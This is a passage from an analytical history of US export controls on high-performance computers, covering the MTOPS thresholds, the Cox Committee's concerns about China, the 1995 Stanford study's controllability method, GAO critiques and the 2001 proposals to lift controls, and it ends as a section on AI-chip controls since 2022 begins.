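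The Cox Committee concluded that China had stolen American design information, including some on the W-88, the warhead carried by Trident submarine missiles. It thought computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might be powerful enough to help China use that information without further nuclear tests. The committee added that stolen American test data would greatly reduce the computing speed China needed. If so, the same computer could be nearly useless to a weapons laboratory without such data and very valuable to one that had it, a difference the computer's MTOPS rating did not measure.

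### Aircraft, submarines and sensors

Supporters of denial also pointed to conventional weapons. The table gives some of the levels that McLoughlin and Fergusson list for military work.

| MTOPS | Military use |
|---|---|
| 4,000 to 6,000 | Design of strike aircraft; sensors that find submarines without using sound |
| 8,000 to 9,000 | Modelling the sea floor in shallow water for submarine design |
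| 15,500 to 17,500 | Modelling turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions |
| 20,000 to 22,000 | Advanced aircraft design; effects of explosions on underground structures |
| 21,125 and above | Submarine design; analysis of sound in shallow water |
| 24,000 and above | Preparing the templates for automatic target recognition |
| 120,000 and above | Processing signals from several lines of sonar towed behind a ship |

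When the tier system began in 1996, the civilian threshold for tier 3 was 7,000 MTOPS, and only the first row of the table was below it. By March 2002 the threshold had risen above every figure in the table. Someone who thought these uses were decisive could reasonably conclude that the government had given up the controls in six years.

However, the figures mostly describe the computers that American programmes used, and researchers generally use the fastest machine they can get. The Cox Committee acknowledged that many programs would run on slower computers with less detail or a longer wait. In its example of weather forecasting, a workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global model with a resolution of 75 miles, while a tactical forecast at 30 miles needed more than 10,000 MTOPS. Nearly 44 per cent of the applications in the American defence community ran below 7,000 MTOPS.

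The argument for a speed limit is stronger for computers that must work in real time than for those used in design work, where users can wait for results. A radar that tracks incoming missiles must process each image before the targets have moved on, so a machine that is too slow is of little use. The committee estimated that some radar processing needed 32,000 to 115,000 MTOPS. But military equipment must also be small, light and power-efficient, and the committee noted that it might therefore require specially built computers instead of the commercial machines that the export rules mainly covered. It also accepted that networks of ordinary computers could handle much of the work of military command and a significant amount of codebreaking.

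Opponents of the controls liked to cite the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, as a counterexample. Engineers designed it on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS, so a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS could not keep that much computing power from anyone. The example comes from a 1999 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the Cray's power at about a quarter of what mass-produced Pentium multiprocessors later offered.

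The example is good evidence against the low thresholds of the late 1990s, but it does not prove that controls had never mattered. Under the 1991 rules, a 958-MTOPS machine was almost five times over the limit, so a foreign aircraft designer could not simply have bought one. By the end of the decade he could. This fits Milhollin's claim that controls gain time, but it also suggests that they gain little when computers improve so quickly.

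The F-22's designers also had long experience with aircraft, engines and materials, which a rival could not get by importing a computer. The Commerce Department made a similar point when it told GAO in 1998 that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. When GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce could cite only the 1995 Stanford study. GAO also noted that the Defense Department's list of militarily critical technologies described high-performance computing as important to modern warfare and to weapons of mass destruction. But a technology can be important without being what a rival most lacks. The Cox Committee itself wrote that China would need better software, test data, systems integration and production methods to get full value from its computers, and that Chinese software lagged further behind than Chinese hardware.

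### What China bought

The committee's export figures attracted attention because they rose so fast. American companies sent China 23 computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence in 1996 and 123 in 1997. For the first three quarters of 1998 they notified the Commerce Department of plans to send 434 more. The committee added 23 machines that the government had licensed between 1994 and 1998, and concluded that China might have received 603 in all.

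The word "might" is needed because the 434 sales were only intended. They were worth about $97 million, or some $223,000 each, when a large Cray cost about $30 million. The committee reported that about 77 per cent of the machines were under 4,000 MTOPS. That share seems to cover only the most recent exports, because it represents 388 machines, which would be 64 per cent of 603. Either way, most were at the bottom of the range that the committee found useful for nuclear work, though it could not say how useful.

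The buyers were a better reason for concern than the computers' speeds. Chinese organisations working on missiles, spacecraft, submarines and military aircraft had obtained American machines, and some sales had broken the export rules. Thompson, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, feared the harm would spread further. He reminded Hoydysh that intelligence officers had told the Senate that China was still the world's greatest proliferator of weapons of mass destruction.

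The committee acknowledged that it was mostly guessing how China used the computers. Much of its chapter describes what the machines "could" do, such as help design a stealthy cruise missile, model the spread of a chemical agent or probe American information networks. The committee was firmer about nuclear weapons, but not quite consistent. It wrote in its summary that China "has been using" high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but in the body of the chapter it judged that China was "almost certain to use" American ones. The public version of the report gives no direct evidence that a particular American computer ran a nuclear weapons code in China.

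The executive branch knew little more about conventional weapons. When GAO asked how particular countries would use fast computers to develop missiles, conventional arms, or chemical and biological weapons, officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had no information. A Defense Department study begun in early 1998 was still unfinished that September. Milhollin told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the United States had always used its fastest computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes, and that it was reasonable to expect others to do the same. This is a fair presumption for a country with an active weapons programme, but it does not help an official decide whether a 3,000-MTOPS server would make any difference to that programme.

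Supporters of denial could argue that the government had relaxed the rules without trying to assess how much fast computers would help foreign weapons programmes. Before the 1996 change, scientists at the weapons laboratories had gathered information on how countries of concern could use fast computers in nuclear design, but the Commerce Department told GAO that this information had played no part in the decision. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat because nobody had asked it to. At the May 2000 hearing, GAO's Harold Johnson told senators that a proper assessment might show that the dangerous uses lay well above the existing thresholds. The government could then lift many controls and concentrate on the few that mattered. He said an assessment could equally show that the thresholds should be lower.

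### What the Cox Committee recommended

McLoughlin and Fergusson list four recommendations from the committee. The first was a law requiring tests of computers proposed for export, to see what buyers could do by clustering or otherwise combining them. The second was a yearly assessment by the intelligence agencies of the threat from computer exports to China. The third was a law requiring open checks on how China used the machines; if China did not cooperate, the United States would lower the speed of the computers it sold there and refuse some licences. The fourth would have required the President to press other computer-making countries to adopt similar policies.

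None of these was a ban. The administration agreed that sales to China should be for commercial use and that American officials should be able to see how buyers used licensed machines, though it said no country would accept inspections without notice. It also said it was already reviewing the military uses of different kinds of computer. The intelligence assessment would have addressed the main weakness of the committee's report, which was the lack of evidence about what Chinese users were doing.

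"Denial" is a slightly misleading name for what this side wanted. Milhollin told the senators that he was talking about licensing exports and that the government approved over 90 per cent of applications. He gave them a list of 50 Chinese companies that he considered dangerous buyers and proposed that any order from them should require a licence application. He could not understand why exporters disliked the ten-day notice, since it gave them a free official opinion on whether a customer was a problem. Hoydysh replied that the government's review was only part of the wait. American sellers, unlike foreign ones, also needed a certificate from the Chinese government, which could take two to six weeks.

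### Restraint at a cost

The two sides differed more sharply over what to do when a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere. A bill before the Senate in 2000 would have lifted controls on goods that were available abroad or sold in large numbers at home. Thompson called the government's reliance on manufacturers' production plans a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He also feared a "race to the bottom" if the United States lifted controls on goods that its allies still required licences for.

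Milhollin applied the bill's wording to other goods and concluded that it would free from export controls special steel and carbon fibres for uranium centrifuges, and the high-precision switches used to fire nuclear weapons. Iraq had recently tried to buy 120 such switches as spare parts for kidney-treatment machines. Milhollin said that even North Korean rocket motors would meet the test of foreign availability, since several countries were buying them. Hoydysh answered that the bill let the President override a release, and that the industry did not want to sell computers to rogue or terrorist states.

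Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut then asked Milhollin whether America should refuse to sell a dangerous item that really was widely available. Milhollin said it should, for a moral and a practical reason. Israelis had found German markings on fragments of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Tel Aviv during the Gulf War, and he did not want anyone to find American ones. He also thought that no system of controls could last if each member sold whatever it expected the others to sell. Some country had to refuse first, he argued, and the United States had always done so.

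Milhollin offered a recent case as proof. A Chinese company had tried to buy an American five-axis machine tool, which can cut complicated shapes for aircraft and missiles. The sale stalled after newspapers exposed it, and a European company filled the order. Milhollin called this "a victory" because American diplomats could still ask Europeans to refuse the next sale to Iran without the Europeans pointing to an American sale to China. When Lieberman asked whether such restraint was worth some economic damage, Milhollin said it was, though "you are going to take some hits."

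By this standard a control can succeed even when the buyer gets what it wants. The claim is hard to test, because the control's main benefit is that an ally does not make a future sale, and Milhollin gave no example of a sale forgone because of the machine-tool case. His evidence from the Cold War was better. He said that CoCom had leaked, but that Soviet buyers who evaded it often got no training, manuals or spare parts, and the equipment was soon useless. Hoydysh, who had attended CoCom for seven years, agreed that denying support would slow a buyer down, but doubted that Washington could repeat the effort against China, because the allies no longer agreed that China was a threat and had refused to make it a target of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

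Hoydysh also accepted some limits on sales, telling the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the industry did not think its most powerful computers should go to tier 3 countries at all. It wanted looser controls on business servers with two, four or eight processors, which buyers could get from many sources, and he objected to calling these machines supercomputers. In support, he quoted Bryen, who had told the House the year before that he saw no point in "an export control system that tilts at windmills" and wanted controls the government could enforce.

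## The case for controlling only what can be controlled

Bryen's remark about windmills expressed a position between denying fast computers to rivals and lifting the controls altogether. Its supporters accepted that a fast computer could help a hostile weapons programme, but they thought a threshold was useless if a determined buyer could easily get a machine above it. They thought the government should work out which machines it could still keep track of and control only those. *Building on the Basics*, the 1995 Stanford study, turned this view into a method for choosing a threshold and became the basis for much of the policy that President Clinton announced that October.

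Two of its three authors, Seymour Goodman and Peter Wolcott, had been working on the problem since at least 1992. That December they took a paper to a joint meeting of the American and Russian academies of sciences. It was published as *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994). One of their Russian co-authors headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the weapons laboratory that later obtained the IBM machines. The team had only about three months for the 1995 study because the government wanted advice before talks with Japan later that year. They reviewed Defense Department data on some 700 computing projects, interviewed the people working on a small fraction of them, and warned that some errors were bound to remain.

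### Three premises

Goodman and colleagues reasoned that controls on computers depend on three premises. The first is that some problems of great importance to national security can be solved only badly, or not at all, without a fast computer. The second is that some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems. The third is that the computers have features that allow governments to control who gets them.

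If ordinary computers could handle every important problem, or if no hostile country could use the results, there would be no reason for controls. A country that cannot build modern aircraft gains little from a computer that can design them. If buyers could easily get high-performance computers anyway, controls would have a purpose but would not work.

According to the paper, all three premises had held during the Cold War and still held in 1995, though less firmly. Smaller and more numerous threats had replaced the Soviet Union. Manufacturers now built fast computers from processors designed for workstations. American forces were using fast computers for more purposes, increasingly aboard ships and aircraft as well as in design offices.

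The study rejected the oldest justifications for the controls. It concluded, as the Energy Department did three years later, that a country needed little computing power to develop its first nuclear weapons. It put the requirement below 1,500 MTOPS, a level that nobody could control any longer. It also rejected codebreaking, which President Bush had listed among the reasons for the controls only three years earlier. The most demanding way to break a code is to try every possible key, and a codebreaker can divide the keys among many ordinary computers that don't need to communicate. The remaining justifications mainly concerned conventional weapons and the computers that military forces use in the field.

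### How the method finds a threshold

The method starts with the least computing power that each military application needs, which often depends on how long the user can wait. A codebreaker's answer may be useless after 24 hours. Systems that detect missiles may have only seconds, while aircraft designers work best if they get results overnight. The researchers asked practitioners to name the smallest machine on which they could do the job. Practitioners were not used to this question because they always wanted faster computers, and the researchers conceded that the answers could be rather subjective.

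The minimum computing power a project needs can be far below what people use. Lockheed designed the F-117A, the first stealth aircraft, on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS. Its senior computing specialists estimated that a machine of 0.8 MTOPS, less than a two-hundredth as fast, would have been just enough. An export limit based on the computer Lockheed used would therefore have protected much less than it seemed to.

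The study's chart of computing power over time shows each application as a "stalactite" whose tip marks the minimum power it needs. The tip moves down over the years as better software gets the same result from fewer calculations. Engineers tend to use faster computers for bigger problems, but that does not change the minimum for the original problem.

A curve rises from below to meet the stalactites. It shows the performance of the best machine whose spread governments cannot in practice prevent, a level called the lower bound of controllability. The best machines that restricted countries already had would set this level if they were faster, but by 1995 Western workstations and servers had overtaken most, if not all, of the computers built in Russia, China and India. Once the curve passes the tip of a stalactite, export controls can no longer keep that application from a rival.

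A valid threshold has to be above the performance of computers that can't be controlled and below the minimum that at least some important applications need. Controls would have no application left to protect if uncontrollable computers were fast enough for all of them, and no computer left to control if those machines caught up with the fastest on the market. Within these limits, the government can set the threshold at the bottom of the range and control everything it can. It can also raise the threshold to just below what the next important application needs, since controlling the machines in between protects nothing. Or it can weigh sales against security and give up a few applications to free a large market. Ideally the threshold would be above the speeds at which most computers sell and below those that many military applications need, but such a level might not exist.

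All these estimates of minimum computing needs came from American experience. The authors acknowledged that scientists with poor hardware sometimes write more efficient programs, so a Russian or Chinese laboratory might manage with less. The true minimums would then be lower than estimated, and the controls would protect fewer applications.

### What makes a computer controllable

The term "uncontrollable" described machines that officials and manufacturers could not track at a tolerable cost, and for which a buyer who evaded the rules would lose little time or money. A government might still stop some sales of such machines. Several features determine whether a machine is controllable.

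A traditional supercomputer is large and may need liquid cooling and a special power supply. Its maker sells it directly to the user, then installs and services it, so the maker knows where it is and has some idea of what it does. A workstation or small server fits in an ordinary room and often reaches the customer through dealers, so no single company follows it from the factory to the user. Tracking also gets harder as more machines are sold. A dozen are easy to track, but manufacturers' estimates of the number at which tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

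Many universities and company departments could spend up to about half a million dollars on their own authority, so models whose cheapest version cost less than that had a much larger market. Computers also become harder to trace as they age, because owners replace and resell them. One manufacturer said customers removed half of its machines within four years.

The authors worried most about how easily computers could be upgraded. In 1994 a PowerChallenge from Silicon Graphics, the California workstation company, cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of 18. A buyer could import a small version below the threshold and add processors later without telling the maker. Owners of Cray's CS6400 could even add them while the machine was running.

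The study classed the CS6400 and Silicon Graphics' Challenge series as the most powerful uncontrollable computers of mid-1995. Both manufacturers were confident that they still knew where nearly all of these machines were, but they could not know how many processors each owner had added. The study relied heavily on this point in calling the machines uncontrollable.

A new model can still be controlled when it first goes on sale, because few people own one and there is no second-hand market. The authors assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, by which time a newer one would be replacing it. This rule also helped them forecast that machines coming onto the market in 1995 would be uncontrollable in 1997. They admitted that two years might be too long. Workstation makers often made 70 to 90 per cent of a model's lifetime sales in that period, so some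 models might be beyond control after one year.

The study left clusters out of its threshold calculation, although it considered most of them impossible to control. Buyers could link ordinary workstations with commercial network equipment and free software, but the links were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a single parallel machine. This mattered a great deal when the computers had to keep exchanging results rather than work separately. In one weather-forecasting test, up to 16 linked IBM workstations ran four times slower than a single Cray processor, and using more than eight brought little improvement. A threshold based on a cluster's combined speed would therefore have freed single machines from control that were much more useful than the cluster.

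### The numbers for 1995

Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to rise only slightly in 1996, then to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. At least 250 of the world's 500 most powerful installed computers were faster than the lower bound, so there were still machines to control.

The controls were also meant to protect certain applications. One group needed about 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS and included developing underwater sound sensors, processing radar images and running a shipboard system that spotted low-flying missiles by their heat. Another needed about 10,000 MTOPS or more and included forecasting weather for the military, processing images aboard drones and simulating nuclear blasts. The authors set out four ranges for the threshold.

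| Threshold in MTOPS | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 to 5,000 | Controls everything that can be controlled | Soon out of date; critics would say small clusters could match it |
| 5,000 to 7,000 | Gives up very few further applications; lasts through 1996 | Frees few sales at first |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | Some economic gain | Gives up the sensor, radar and missile-detection work |
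| 10,000 to 15,000 | Looser terms for exporters | Gives up weather, drone and blast applications before it is necessary |

A threshold of 7,000 MTOPS was defensible because few applications needed between 4,000 and 7,000. Raising the threshold to that level sacrificed little security, and stopping there kept the next group of applications under control. The lower bound would soon reach 7,000 anyway. Manufacturers had sold only a few dozen machines of this power worldwide, so the immediate commercial benefit was small, but the authors expected the machines' price to fall below a million dollars within one to three years and demand to grow.

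The administration adopted 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3. Its threshold of 2,000 for military buyers is harder to reconcile with the study, because a missile laboratory could presumably get an uncontrollable machine as easily as a bank could. Officials could not explain the lower threshold to GAO. The study suggests one possible defence, which is that a low threshold might be useful as a trigger for examining individual sales, even if it could not keep the machines out of a country.

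### Yearly reviews and other advantages

The authors wanted the government to repeat the analysis at least once a year. They complained that officials had put off earlier reviews until pressure from industry became intense. Updating the lower bound would take little effort, since officials could find most of what they needed in trade publications, manufacturers' literature and the public list of the 500 fastest machines.

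Studying the applications would take more work. The authors proposed that officials list the applications important enough to justify controls, then remove each one as soon as people could run it on uncontrollable machines at a similar cost. Those who wanted looser rules could reasonably share the burden of proving that an application should come off the list. The authors also doubted that a single speed rating was enough to identify the machines that mattered.

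The government followed part of this advice in 1999, when it promised reviews twice as often as the study had asked. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), matching the controls to advances in technology had kept them enforceable. The work on applications lagged behind. When GAO asked officials in 1998, they still knew little about foreign military uses other than nuclear weapons. They could therefore tell more easily which computers were common than which were dangerous.

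Goodman and colleagues also thought the United States relied too much on denial. In their view, controls succeeded if they made a rival spend more money, time and effort to get a computer, even if the rival eventually got one. The United States could also stay ahead by giving its military users new technology sooner, improving procurement and making better use of their long experience. They thought an adversary would almost inevitably use an American computer against Americans one day, and that hardware controls could do little to prevent it.

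### GAO's criticism

GAO examined the study in its September 1998 report on the 1996 rules and concluded that it contained no empirical evidence or analysis showing that the machines were uncontrollable. The study listed the features that mattered but gave only vague limits, such as the estimate of 200 to several thousand machines. It described the cost of tracking computers as intolerable without calculating it. It also assumed that some American machines would leak to restricted countries. When GAO asked government agencies for cases in which such countries had upgraded American computers beyond the legal limit, the agencies offered none.

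This criticism is partly fair. The study's considerable evidence on prices, sales channels and upgrades shows that evasion would have been easy, but not that buyers were evading the rules. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that they complied, because an upgrade that needs no help from the maker is hard to detect and American officials had inspected few machines abroad.

GAO also objected that the study described only American military uses, although the government had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do. Goodman replied that the government did not collect such information systematically. The study did include a rough table of selected countries' abilities, but it left the proper assessment to policymakers and the intelligence agencies. It also recommended gathering better data, but the administration changed the rules without waiting for this to be done.

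Some of the disagreement was about what "availability" meant. GAO looked for foreign companies that sold comparable computers to tier 3 countries without restriction, and found that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available from such companies. The Commerce Department called this an outdated Cold War test, because computers now spread through a global market. The Stanford researchers were worried mostly about American machines passing through dealers and second-hand sales, so GAO's finding about foreign suppliers did not refute their argument.

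By then a sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), had applied the same premises to newer machines. Young (1998), who put a transcript online, noted in *HPC Report* that the sequel contained short accounts of some 200 projects. To address upgrading, the sequel also proposed that the government judge each computer by the highest speed it could reach, whatever its speed when it left the factory. A two-processor machine with room for 18 would count as an 18-processor one.

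GAO saw this as evidence against the 1995 study, since changing the procedure could apparently make "uncontrollable" machines controllable again. It asked the government to assess that change, and also to assess requiring makers to modify computers for tier 3 so that buyers could not upgrade them. GAO had a good point, because the study had relied so heavily on upgrades. But the new procedure would have required licences for many small, cheap machines that their owners might never expand, and it would not have stopped anyone from reselling a computer.

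### How the forecasts turned out

In May 1998, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration announced a sequel to the 1995 study in *Advances in Computer Technology Make Export Controls More Difficult*. The bureau said the study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The study had also made a stronger claim, that computers twice that fast were already uncontrollable in 1995.

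Their forecast of about 7,500 MTOPS by 1997 seems to have been early. GAO counted 3,967 high-performance computers exported by American companies between January 1996 and September 1997. About 58 per cent were rated between 2,000 and 3,000 MTOPS, and only 329 were above 7,000. These figures leave out machines in the United States and later upgrades, so they understate the computing power available. But in the summer of 1999, about two years after the forecast date, the Bureau of Export Administration still described only computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS as uncontrollable.

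The prediction that the lower bound would exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade looks more accurate. The civilian threshold for tier 3 rose to 20,000 in February 2000 and to 28,000 later that year. However, these increases don't independently confirm the prediction, because the government had based much of its 1999 revision on a 1998 study by the same researchers. GAO also doubted that machines of this class were as common as officials implied.

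The government had also stopped waiting for computers to become uncontrollable in the study's sense. Under the two-year rule, a server that first went on sale in 2002 would have counted as uncontrollable in 2004. But President Bush raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 because of Itanium servers that most of their expected makers had not yet built. This loosened controls well beyond what the study's principle justified, since the servers had not yet spread widely enough to be hard to track.

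The study's broadest forecast was that computers whose export could not be controlled could already run most national security applications, or would be able to by the end of the decade. This was already largely true for research and design. More than two-thirds of the weapons development applications in the study's data could run on computers below the 1995 lower bound, and about 5 per cent of the remainder needed 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS.

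By contrast, nearly all the applications the paper examined for computers used in the field needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and most needed more than 10,000, often in a machine small and tough enough for an aircraft or a ship. An office server would not have met that need, even at 16,000 MTOPS. GAO later estimated that computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's needs. This supports the general trend, but the estimate covers machines much faster than those the paper predicted would be uncontrollable by 2000.

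In their 1998 study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer assessed the three premises and judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found plenty of military uses for fast computers, but it was becoming hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that would suffer severely without a computer the government could still control.

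## The case for lifting the controls

In 1998 Goodman and his colleagues still thought that some computers were worth controlling. Over the next three years the Defense Science Board, a second Pentagon study and a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, went further. They argued that restricting ordinary commercial technology damaged the American military, because the military now depended on the companies that lost the sales. The National Academies subpanel had made part of this argument in 1991, when it warned that trying to control uncontrollable products hurt American competitiveness, wasted government resources and weakened the credibility of export controls in general.

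### How exports pay for defence

The argument begins with the Pentagon's shrinking budget. The *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Globalization and Security* (Hicks, 1999) reported that procurement spending had fallen by 70 per cent in real terms since the late 1980s, and research spending by 25 per cent. Civilian companies were investing heavily in electronics and software, so the military bought more components from them for its weapons. This also gave it newer technology, because a defence system took about 18 years to develop and most commercial products took far less.

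Commercial customers therefore pay for much of the research behind the next generation of chips, and many of those customers are abroad. Senator Daniel Akaka of Hawaii noted in May 2000 that the American computer industry earned more than half its revenue from exports. In January 2002 a former Clinton official told a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the military's electronics suppliers relied on exports, and certainly not on defence sales, to fund their research. Hoydysh, speaking for the computer makers' coalition, had told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that profits from sales abroad paid for the research that kept American companies ahead.

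If this is right, refusing an export can weaken the military as well as the company. A firm that loses a market to a foreign competitor has less to spend on its next processor, and the Pentagon may eventually have to buy from the competitor. Senator Robert Bennett of Utah said at a March 2001 hearing that this prospect had changed the mind of John Hamre, who had firmly opposed exports of fast computers as deputy secretary of defence and later became president of CSIS (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, 2001). Bennett recalled that Hamre had woken one night and realised that foreign manufacturers might overtake American ones by selling in markets that the Americans could not enter.

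Supporters of lifting the controls also thought that the controls did little to limit a rival's computing power. GAO concluded in December 2000 that controls on individual machines could not stop a country from linking slower, uncontrolled ones. According to Akaka, even Sony's forthcoming PlayStation 2 had a processor that exceeded Japan's export limit, and Japan changed its rules rather than restrict a games console.

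Bennett gave the example of Juno Online Services, an internet provider that had announced in February 2001 that it might run calculations on its free subscribers' home computers while their screen savers were on. The company thought these computers together could outperform the world's fastest supercomputer. Such a network would suit only problems that divide into independent pieces, as codebreaking does, so it could not replace a weapons laboratory's computer. But export controls could not restrict it, because nobody would have to ship a computer.

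Hicks added two further drawbacks of export controls. A government that trusts them may fail to notice that its adversaries already have equally good equipment. It also gives up a supplier's advantages, such as knowing the buyer's systems and being able to withhold spare parts and training. This last point applies better to fighter aircraft than to office servers, which a buyer can run without much help from the maker.

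The weakest step in the argument is from lost sales to a weaker military, because it depends on how many sales the controls prevent. Milhollin told the senators in 2000 that tier 3 took only about 5 per cent of American exports of high-performance computers. Hoydysh answered that the share would grow, and asked how people would react to a 5 per cent cut in the defence budget. The comparison is a little unfair, since most licence applications succeeded, so the companies were not losing the whole 5 per cent. At the 2001 hearing, GAO's Jeffrey Phillips called Hamre's worry legitimate. But he pointed out that the Pentagon was replacing specially built computers with mass-market ones, so it might come to rely on foreign suppliers whatever the export rules were.

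### What the reports recommended

The Defense Science Board's task force wanted the Defense Department to protect only those technologies that the United States alone possessed and that an essential military capability depended on. The department would guard these more closely than before, with "higher walls around a much smaller group". To decide what belonged in the group, it would keep a short, regularly revised list of essential capabilities and a database of what was on sale around the world. A modern weapon combines many technologies, some of them available to anyone, so the task force put protecting the know-how for combining them ahead of protecting the individual parts.

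The task force wanted the Defense Department to stop reviewing licences for arms exports when foreign companies sold the same products, and to leave those decisions to the State Department. Robert Lieberman, the Pentagon's assistant inspector general for auditing, was more cautious about giving up such reviews. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in May 2000 that no dual-use item should come off the control list without the Defense Department's agreement, unless the President ordered it. He did not think the sale of similar goods elsewhere was enough reason to decontrol items useful for weapons of mass destruction.

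The second Pentagon report, *Export Control of High Performance Computing*, dated 2 February 2001, dealt specifically with computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute it to the Defense Science Board, but a Nextgov story, *Export limits may shift to software* (2001), mentions only Delores Etter, the deputy under secretary of defence who released it. The report concluded that buyers had been able to get round the MTOPS limits easily since late 1999, and that rules written for supercomputers now restricted small and medium-sized servers. It recommended abandoning the limits and protecting the software that the government used for national security work, because a fast computer is of little use for such work without specialised programs.

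The CSIS commission had 28 members from industry, government, universities and policy institutes. A 2000 CSIS press release, *Technology Export Controls*, promised a first report in time for the next president's transition team, but the report appeared only in April 2001, three months after George W. Bush took office. *Computer Exports and National Security*, by Owens, Schlesinger and Woolsey, proposed ending the Cold War controls, strengthening those aimed at weapons proliferation, and helping the United States gain a security advantage from information technology sooner. James Schlesinger had been defence secretary and James Woolsey director of the CIA, so the proposal had support from outside the computer industry.

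The commission distinguished two meanings of national security. In the narrow sense, it means good weapons and forces ready to fight, and a country can improve it by holding back an opponent's technology. In the broad sense, it includes a strong economy. Computers mattered to both, so a restriction that improved security in the narrow sense could harm it in the broad sense.

The commission was also the most sceptical about measurement. McLoughlin and Fergusson quote its statement that "neither MTOPS nor any other parameter constitutes an adequate measure of system performance." The commission reasoned that fast computers were no longer mainly single machines, and that a fixed rating could not describe clusters or computers linked over the internet. McLoughlin and Fergusson say the Defense Science Board did offer some technical alternatives to MTOPS.

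The two groups agreed more on software. Washington Technology's *Study* (2002) reports that the commission also wanted the Defense Department to protect military programs and databases, partly through the export rules for munitions. Hamre explained that nobody could develop a new fighter aircraft with commercial code. This fits the Cox Committee's finding that Chinese software lagged further behind than Chinese hardware.

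The computer makers' coalition asked for much less than the commission did. In May 2000 Hoydysh told the senators that he supported effective controls, but that the existing ones made officials spend time on common servers and left them less for the goods that mattered. He wanted companies to be able to sell servers with four Itanium processors, rated at about 27,000 MTOPS, without prior review, starting in January 2001. He also wanted Congress to cut its six-month wait to 30 days. Officials needed at least another three months to agree on a new limit, so companies had to predict their products up to a year ahead, and in the previous round they had failed to foresee how soon Apple's new Macintosh would arrive. The government went well beyond his request. By late March 2001 a company could ship a computer of up to 85,000 MTOPS to most buyers in tier 3 without giving notice.

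### Clinton's proposal and the replies to it

On 10 January 2001, ten days before he left office, President Clinton came out in favour of ending the controls. His reason, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, was that no meaningful standard existed for deciding what to control. He recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the computer provisions of the 1998 Act. According to GAO's assessment of the plan, *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (Westin 2001), the government would remove controls on computer exports to all but seven countries, presumably those in tier 4. It would also abolish the advance notices and the annual list of sales to tier 3, and develop stronger controls on software critical to national security.

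That March, Westin told the senators that nobody had yet worked out what the software controls would be. Inspectors can visit a computer, but a program can be copied across a border over a network in minutes, and an engineer's skills are even harder to inspect. The Defense Science Board's task force had itself warned that controlling access to buildings did little to stop a spy who worked over a network or a trusted employee who turned traitor, and it recalled that Americans with the highest security clearances had given critical information to foreign countries. Still, ordinary businesses have no use for a nuclear weapons code, so the government can keep one secret without costing a computer maker any sales.

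Westin also questioned the Defense Department study behind the plan, which seems to have been the one that Etter released. The study concluded that tier 3 countries had the expertise to build clusters of any speed, but officials could not give GAO any evidence for this. The study also rejected some new ways of measuring computers as too costly without estimating what they would cost.

GAO agreed with the critics that MTOPS was an invalid measure and that the existing system was ineffective, but it wanted a panel of experts to compare the alternatives before the government gave up on controlling hardware. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already reviewing similar questions, but they provided no documents showing this when GAO asked for them.

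Even a poor measure could bring a doubtful sale to officials' attention. Between February 1998 and September 2000, exporters sent the government 3,764 completed notices of planned sales to tier 3. Commerce told them to apply for a licence for 204 of these sales. It approved 39 of the applications with conditions, refused 12 and returned 153 without approval, sometimes because of concerns about the buyer and sometimes because information was missing. Officials at Commerce and Defense took the low numbers as evidence that the notices were not useful. Westin replied that nobody could judge how much the 165 unapproved sales mattered until the government had assessed what such computers would do for foreign weapons programmes. Officials did, however, use the notices to hold up sales that would otherwise have needed no licence.

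Without the notices, the government would have to rely more on exporters to judge their customers. It already relied on them for information about the market, although they stood to gain if officials accepted that a product was uncontrollable. The Itanium forecast behind the Bush administration's increase of January 2002 showed the danger of trusting them. The general argument is not wrong just because exporters benefit from it, and Pentagon officials such as Hamre had come to the same view. But the exporters' self-interest is a good reason for the government to collect its own evidence.

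Senator Thompson asked why the United States should not also sell computers to Syria and Libya if hardware was really beyond control. The argument from clustering gives no reason to treat those countries differently from China. The better answer is that an embargo on Libya had more chance of holding because, as Hoydysh had told the senators in 2000, America's allies agreed about the rogue states but not about China. But this implies that governments can still control some hardware when the main suppliers cooperate.

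Congress did not follow Clinton's advice. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to the fiscal year 2004 defence bill that would have repealed the computer provisions of the 1998 Act. McLoughlin and Fergusson record the vote as 207 to 217. Repeal would probably have allowed few additional sales at first, because the licensing threshold for tier 3 was already 190,000 MTOPS. But it would have removed the legal obligation that Clinton had cited as his reason for keeping the controls.

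## Export controls on AI chips since 2022

The computer controls that Congress declined to repeal in 2003 stayed in the regulations, but after the switch to APP in 2006 they affected few ordinary sales. The government kept raising the limit as computers improved, and it paid more attention to who was buying. Its main tool for this was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The department often refuses these licences.

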